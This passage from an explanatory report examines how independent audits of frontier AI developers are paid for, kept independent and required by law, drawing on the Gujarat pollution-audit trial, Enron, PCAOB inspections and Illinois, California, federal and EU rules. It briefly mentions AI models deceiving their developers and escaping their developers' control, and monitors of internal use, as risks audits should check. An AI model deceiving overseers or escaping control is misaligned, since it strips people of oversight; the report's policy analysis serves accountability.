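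Companies can also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of approving a weak safeguard. A company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of approval. If it can sound out all five first and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5), even though no auditor has lowered its standards.

Other business with the client makes both problems worse, because a harsh audit could cost the auditor a much larger consulting contract. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

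### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her fellow economists tested the effect of removing most of this conflict. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had needed an outside auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The plants hired the auditors and paid them about $480 per audit on average. The visits and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped the measurements. The state's pollution regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

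The study covered 473 plants around two cities. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of them came under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
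4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers. Back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

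The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard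 deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants reacted most. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment was too small to test the parts of the system separately, so it can't show which of them made the audits more accurate. Reported pollution jumped once auditors were paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients without random assignment.

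The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to learn this, since the old system was such a bad baseline. He credited the study mainly with creating momentum to overcome resistance to reform. The effect was large partly because the old audits were so dishonest. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results on anything like that scale, so changing who pays them would probably achieve less.

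In 2015, Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plants pay a fixed fee. So a company can pay for its own audit as long as it doesn't choose the auditor or set the fee.

### What carries over to six developers

The fixed fee is the easiest measure to apply to audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit of a developer costs $300,000 or more, so one done for $50,000 probably involves paperwork and little real checking.

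Back-checks would work for only part of an AI audit. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model, or compare the same logs with the same usage counts. It could not easily repeat a judgment, such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Checking a fifth of the work in every audit would be better than checking one audit in five. With six developers and one audit each per year, checking one audit in five would leave most auditors unchecked in any given year. When back-checks sampled individual readings in Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

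Random assignment is much harder. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the study, and any of them could measure particles in smoke. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and several of them already work for one or more developers. Developers would also want to know who is getting their secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors, like financial auditors, need time to learn the client's affairs. A third party could perhaps choose an auditor at random from a short list to serve for three years, after letting the developer strike out one name.

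Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. Nobody outside a developer currently has that power under the White House Accord, so more honest reports could change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

Reputation might help where a few well-known auditors share a market, because each has a valuable name to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this but think US experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

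### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. When Carl Bass, a specialist on accounting rules at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron's affairs.

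Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to ask questions, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed the rules for auditors of listed companies:

- Auditors may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets and doing its internal audits. Most other work, such as tax advice, needs approval from the audit committee of the client's board.
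- The audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires and pays the auditor. Managers no longer do.
- The partner who leads the audit must hand over after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, testified for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.
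- A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. This is called a cooling-off period.
- A new body, the PCAOB, registers auditors, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

The client still pays. Congress kept the conflict and tried to control it with bans, a different person doing the hiring, and an inspector.

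### What the inspector finds and what it keeps private

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, with some picked at random. They look at whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, so a serious deficiency doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

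| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The reports available to investors do not name the clients whose audits were deficient. Criticism of a firm's quality control also stays private unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. On 1 September the PCAOB (2026) published further parts of two older reports because problems had not been fixed in time. Keeping the criticism private at first gives firms an incentive to fix problems quickly, but a client may hire a firm without knowing that inspectors have found serious faults in its procedures.

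The process before publication is private too. A firm sees a draft and has 30 days to challenge it with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The public doesn't learn which findings were removed.

### Whether inspection improved audits

The rates depend on how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the auditors are, so their fall may not mean that audits improved. The Big Four's combined rate drifted down through the 2010s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. It then more than doubled, from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Auditors may have become much worse within two years, perhaps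 because of the pandemic, or the inspectors may have become stricter.

The latest drop raises the opposite suspicion. According to the CLS post, the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, not 8%, and an improvement as big as EY's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 tries. That calculation treats the two years' audits as comparable random samples, but inspectors pick most of them by risk, so a change in what they picked could also explain part of the drop. EY credits its $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

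The post suggests, as admitted speculation, that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request. The dates on the four reports spanned nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

The PCAOB's political position makes the suspicion reasonable. Congress created it as a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the PCAOB continue but struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. According to Canadian Accountant, the budget has shrunk by 9% and the staff by about 5%, and the fee that listed companies and brokers pay to fund the PCAOB has fallen by 18.4% to $306 million.

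Punishments have fallen faster. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases before its chair left in July and five after, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) reports a 66% fall in combined PCAOB and SEC penalties against auditors.

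Canada is a useful comparison because its audit regulator, CPAB, answers to different politicians. CPAB (2026) found significant faults in 34% of the files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. These figures are consistent with a real improvement in 2024, but Canada had no big drop in 2025 to match the American one. In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but the agency's own report can't settle whether its standards had slipped.

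Inspection has not eliminated faulty audits. A temporary programme has inspected audits of brokerage firms since 2011. Inspectors still found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, down from over 75% the year before (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

Better evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the US. Some governments, including China's until 2022, kept PCAOB inspectors out, so the PCAOB could inspect only some of these companies' auditors. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in 2016. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, where engineers went back and measured the smoke, because the countries differ in other ways.

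Inspection therefore probably improved audits, but the yearly rates don't show by how much. The directors who hire auditors also use the inspection reports. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that they found trends over time and comparisons between firms particularly helpful, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. A developer's board has no similar reports to consult when it picks an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an inspector similar to the PCAOB for AI.

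### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but it separated before Enron's collapse and had no part in the audit. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group built around Anthropic's model Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

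Accenture therefore profits when businesses trust Claude, and it will also help inform them whether Claude deserves that trust. SEC rules forbid a financial auditor to have a joint business with its client, so the same arrangement would be illegal if Accenture were auditing Anthropic's accounts. The arrangement also conflicts with the September open letter on embedded evaluators, which rules out other significant business with the developer.

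Some facts count in Accenture's favour. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, which puts some distance between the evaluators and the consultants selling Claude. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture plans similar work for other developers. Accenture also struck a business deal with OpenAI days before its business deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture thus has less reason to favour one developer over another, but it still has a reason to make AI in general look safe to buy.

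Accenture's auditors could have a conflict of interest even if Anthropic provided only a small share of the firm's revenue. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. Enron's $52 million was also under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the Houston staff who judged Enron's accounts depended on Enron for their careers. Accenture could reduce this risk by barring bonuses from Claude sales for the evaluation team and having someone outside the Anthropic partnership sign the report.

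Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

### METR's donors and free credits

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. Its donors include foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office. It refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

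METR accepts free credits for developers' models, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, and describes the amount as significant. Credits are hard to turn into salaries, so they are a weaker temptation than cash. But an evaluator that plans its research around them would have to find a lot of money to replace them if a developer stopped providing them. A shared fund could buy the credits instead, or developers could commit to a fixed amount for several years.

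David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His concern has some merit, because METR's ban covers people who work at frontier companies but doesn't mention people who invest in them, and Jane Street bought shares in Anthropic in 2025. That doesn't show that any donor has influenced a report. METR's unflattering findings about Anthropic count against the charge, though Sacks could reply that a favourable slant would show mostly in which questions METR asks.

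Developers still have power over auditors that refuse payment, because the auditors need permission to see the next model. Developers may also have a say in what is published. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

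### Staff who change sides

People often move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. An evaluator who used to work at a developer knows where to look, but may also have friends there and shares in the company. Suppose a researcher leaves with $2 million of shares. If a damaging report would lower the company's value by 5%, writing it would cost the researcher $100,000. Someone who hopes to join a developer next year has a similar reason to be lenient, and disclosure forms will not list that hope.

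Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI, so a two-year ban on anyone who has worked at a developer would exclude many of the best candidates.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. For two years after leaving a developer, evaluators could assess any company but that one. They would have to sell their shares in the developer before starting, or at least stay off its assessments until they can. Evaluators would also step aside from a developer's audit as soon as they start discussing a job there, and could not join the developer for a year after signing a report on it. The auditing organization would probably have to pay them something for that year, or few would accept the rule.

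### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, each of which still leaves someone able to bias the result. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is so little evidence, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

| Who pays or appoints | What it improves | Who could still bend the result |
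|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Money is available at once | The developer, by dropping the auditor or offering it other work |
| All developers pay a levy | No single developer controls the money | Whoever sets the levy or runs the fund, and the largest developers if they sit on its board |
| An insurer pays | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | The insurer, which can ignore harms it doesn't cover |
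| Large customers pay | The payer depends on the product being safe | Customers that have already built their business on the model and don't want bad news |
| Donors pay | The auditor can work without any developer's money | Donors with strong views or investments in AI |
| Taxpayers pay | The auditor needs no commercial clients | Ministers who want to protect a national champion or punish a critic |
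| A third body assigns the auditor | The developer can't shop around | Whoever decides which auditors qualify |

Assignment can be combined with any source of money. Assignment and a central fund are the only options that have worked in a randomised trial. The levy has a precedent in the PCAOB's fee. If thorough audits cost $5 million a year for each of the six signatories, an AI levy would need to raise $30 million, a tenth of what the PCAOB collects. But the PCAOB's recent history shows that officials who dislike an inspector can cut its levy income without changing any law.

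Insurers may be less suited to paying for audits than they seem, because their losses stop at the limit of the policy. An insurer that could lose $500 million has good reason to find out whether a model leaks customers' data, but much less reason to care whether the worst outcome would cost $5 billion or $5 trillion. Insurers are therefore least motivated to pay for careful audits of the largest risks from AI.

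None of these funds will exist by 31 December 2026, when the signatories are due to have hired their auditors, so the developers will have to pay at first. Desai points out that the Accord defines neither independence nor conflicts of interest, and wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before the work begins. The signatories could go further without waiting for a law. Each could let its independent board committee choose the auditor, sign a three-year contract, and put the whole fee in an account that the company can't touch. A developer that disliked the first report then couldn't save money or punish the auditor by cancelling the second.

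## What the laws on AI audits require

No US law now in force requires a frontier AI developer to let an outsider audit how it handles catastrophic risks. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits, starting in January 2028, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Congress hasn't voted on a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans, but no outsider has to check them. The European Union and New York City already require audits of other technology, and their experience shows some of the problems audits can have.

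### Illinois

SB 315's audit duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

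Every year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The auditor must check the developer against both the act and the developer's own framework. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but it sets hardly any minimum for what the developer must do about them. An auditor can check a promise that a monitor covers all internal use and that a person reviews every alert within a day, but has very little to check if the framework promises only "reasonable steps" to monitor internal use. Developers have an incentive to make vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

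The act sets one criterion itself, so the developer can't write it. The section that the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could compare what a company tells the public about its models with what its internal tests found. This comparison may be the most useful part of the audit, if auditors interpret their job that broadly.

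The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But auditors don't need a licence, nobody inspects their work, and the act doesn't ban them from selling the developer other services. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two run a joint business group. The developer picks its own auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

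The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The act doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so a reluctant developer could argue that it owes the auditor only documents. The act's whistleblower rules protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues, but not those who report them to the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor that a monitor was off for a weekend would have to rely on other laws for protection.

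The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

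The state receives the same redacted copy. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters expected that officials might obtain some, but it gives officials no procedure for demanding one. METR comments on the redactions when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but the act doesn't require auditors to do so.

Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and be fined no more than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

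### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the same size of company as the Illinois act. Developers must publish a framework, as well as a report on each new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the developer doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

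New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act follows the same template, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither state requires a yearly audit.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the auditors themselves. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that a covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register. An auditor hired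 under the White House Accord might also have to register if the work covers the same controls.

Registered auditors can't check their own earlier work. They also can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which looks stricter than the Illinois rule. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

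The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. By 2028 a state agency must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier companies.

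Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. While SB 813 was still a bill, the software industry group BSA objected that it was premature to regulate auditors before the state had decided which uses of AI need auditing. BSA has a point about which should come first, but Illinois has the opposite problem, because from 2028 it will require audits without any official way to tell a good auditor from a bad one, and a register takes time to set up.

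California has made one kind of AI audit compulsory, for a different risk. SB 1119, also signed in September, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill would require two kinds of outside check.

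The **compliance audit** is nearly identical to the Illinois one. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A third party would check every year whether the developer follows its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, the auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff, records and systems, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less room to be vague.

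The **adequacy assessment** would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

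This means the developer no longer sets the criterion, but the new one is hard to apply. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the assessor simply multiplies cost by probability, the model passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An assessor who estimates the chance at 1% would pass the model and one who estimates it at 3% would fail it, and the science of evaluation isn't good enough to determine who is right. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

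The procedure is stronger than the criterion:

1. The organisation reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and must describe any limits on its access.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the organisation what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The organisation has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they consider too broad, and the department can read the full text.

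The organisation must also issue a new report within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

The developer would still choose and pay the organisation, but the organisation would have a reason to be strict: it would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. In return, the bill would give licensed organisations almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main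 reasons financial auditors are careful, and under this bill only the risk of losing the licence would replace it.

The bill also contradicts itself on whether officials can see full compliance audit reports. One passage gives them only a redacted version, even on request. Another requires developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any publication they redact under the same section, which seems to include the audit report. For adequacy assessments, the bill explicitly gives officials the full text.

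Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the first compliance audits would be due to begin by March 2028. Developers would have a year to arrange an adequacy assessment after the first organisation with room for clients gets its licence, so those assessments might not start until 2029.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If passed as written, the bill could cancel the Illinois audits before the federal ones begin.

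Trahan now seems to want federal law to set a minimum and let stricter state laws survive. She published an outline of this approach on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

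The bill was still in committee at the start of December and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. OpenAI supports the independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The larger obstacle may be President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

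### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

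Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to test such models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can test frontier models, developers could use this second exception quite often.

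The developer sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The model report includes any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or an explanation of why there were none. The public gets summaries at most. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and outside evaluators only supply evidence.

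The EU does require independent audits outside AI. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for one each year, to check their compliance with the act's rules on matters such as illegal content and risks to minors. Auditors can't sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't serve for more than ten years in a row. They must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a version without confidential details. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

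Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Accounting firms did most of the audits, and they ran into three problems:

- One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so negative opinions were common even for platforms that met most of their duties. If a platform has 50 duties and a 98% chance of passing each one independently, it has only a 36% chance (0.98^50) of a clean record. Readers have to look at the individual findings.
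- The act contains vague duties, such as acting "diligently", and auditors relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. An Illinois auditor will face the same difficulty with a developer's framework.
- Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least informative where the public had most reason for doubt.

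### New York City's hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor measure the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

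If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure. But publishing a low ratio increases the risk of a discrimination lawsuit, because American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

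New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of bias audits of automated hiring tools, but it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

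Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. This could be because hiring tools are fairer than critics feared, or because employers with bad results decided the law didn't cover them and so didn't publish their audits.

The city did little to check compliance with the law. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement (2025) found that the responsible department received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

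The frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem. Revenue and training compute are easier to establish than how much attention a recruiter pays to a score, and nobody doubts that Google or OpenAI is covered. Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and will publish a list of those that have, so a missing company will be noticeable. However, developers still have similar discretion over the details. They decide how their frameworks define a dangerous capability, and they judge when internal use has become "extensive" enough to require a review of safeguards. A simple remedy would be to require a developer that claims an exemption to publish a signed explanation, which the auditor would then check.

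### The laws compared

The table leaves out most exceptions. "Not published" means information that goes to officials but not to the public.

| Law | Who is covered | Outside check and its criterion | Who may do it | Published | Not published | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Yearly audit against the act and the developer's framework | Competent third party with no financial interest | Summary, redacted report | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
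| California SB 53 | Same | None | – | Framework, model reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Auditors | None required | Registered auditors; official designation is optional | Register of auditors | No routine audit reports | Removal from the register | 2028 to 2029, some steps earlier |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | None | – | Framework, model reports | Incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
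| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending in three years | Yearly audit against the developer's framework | As in Illinois | Summary, redacted report | Possibly the full report | $1 million a day | A year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending in three years | At least every six months, on whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed organisation | Summary, redacted report | Full report | $1 million a day | A year after the first licence |
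| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Tests, with no pass mark set by the Code | Qualified independent evaluators | Summaries at most | Framework, model reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms with 45 million EU users | Yearly audit against the act | Independent expert auditor | Report without confidential details | Full report | 6% of turnover | First reports in 2024 |
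| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Yearly bias measurement, no pass mark | Independent auditor | Summary of results | Nothing routinely | $1,500 per violation | July 2023 |

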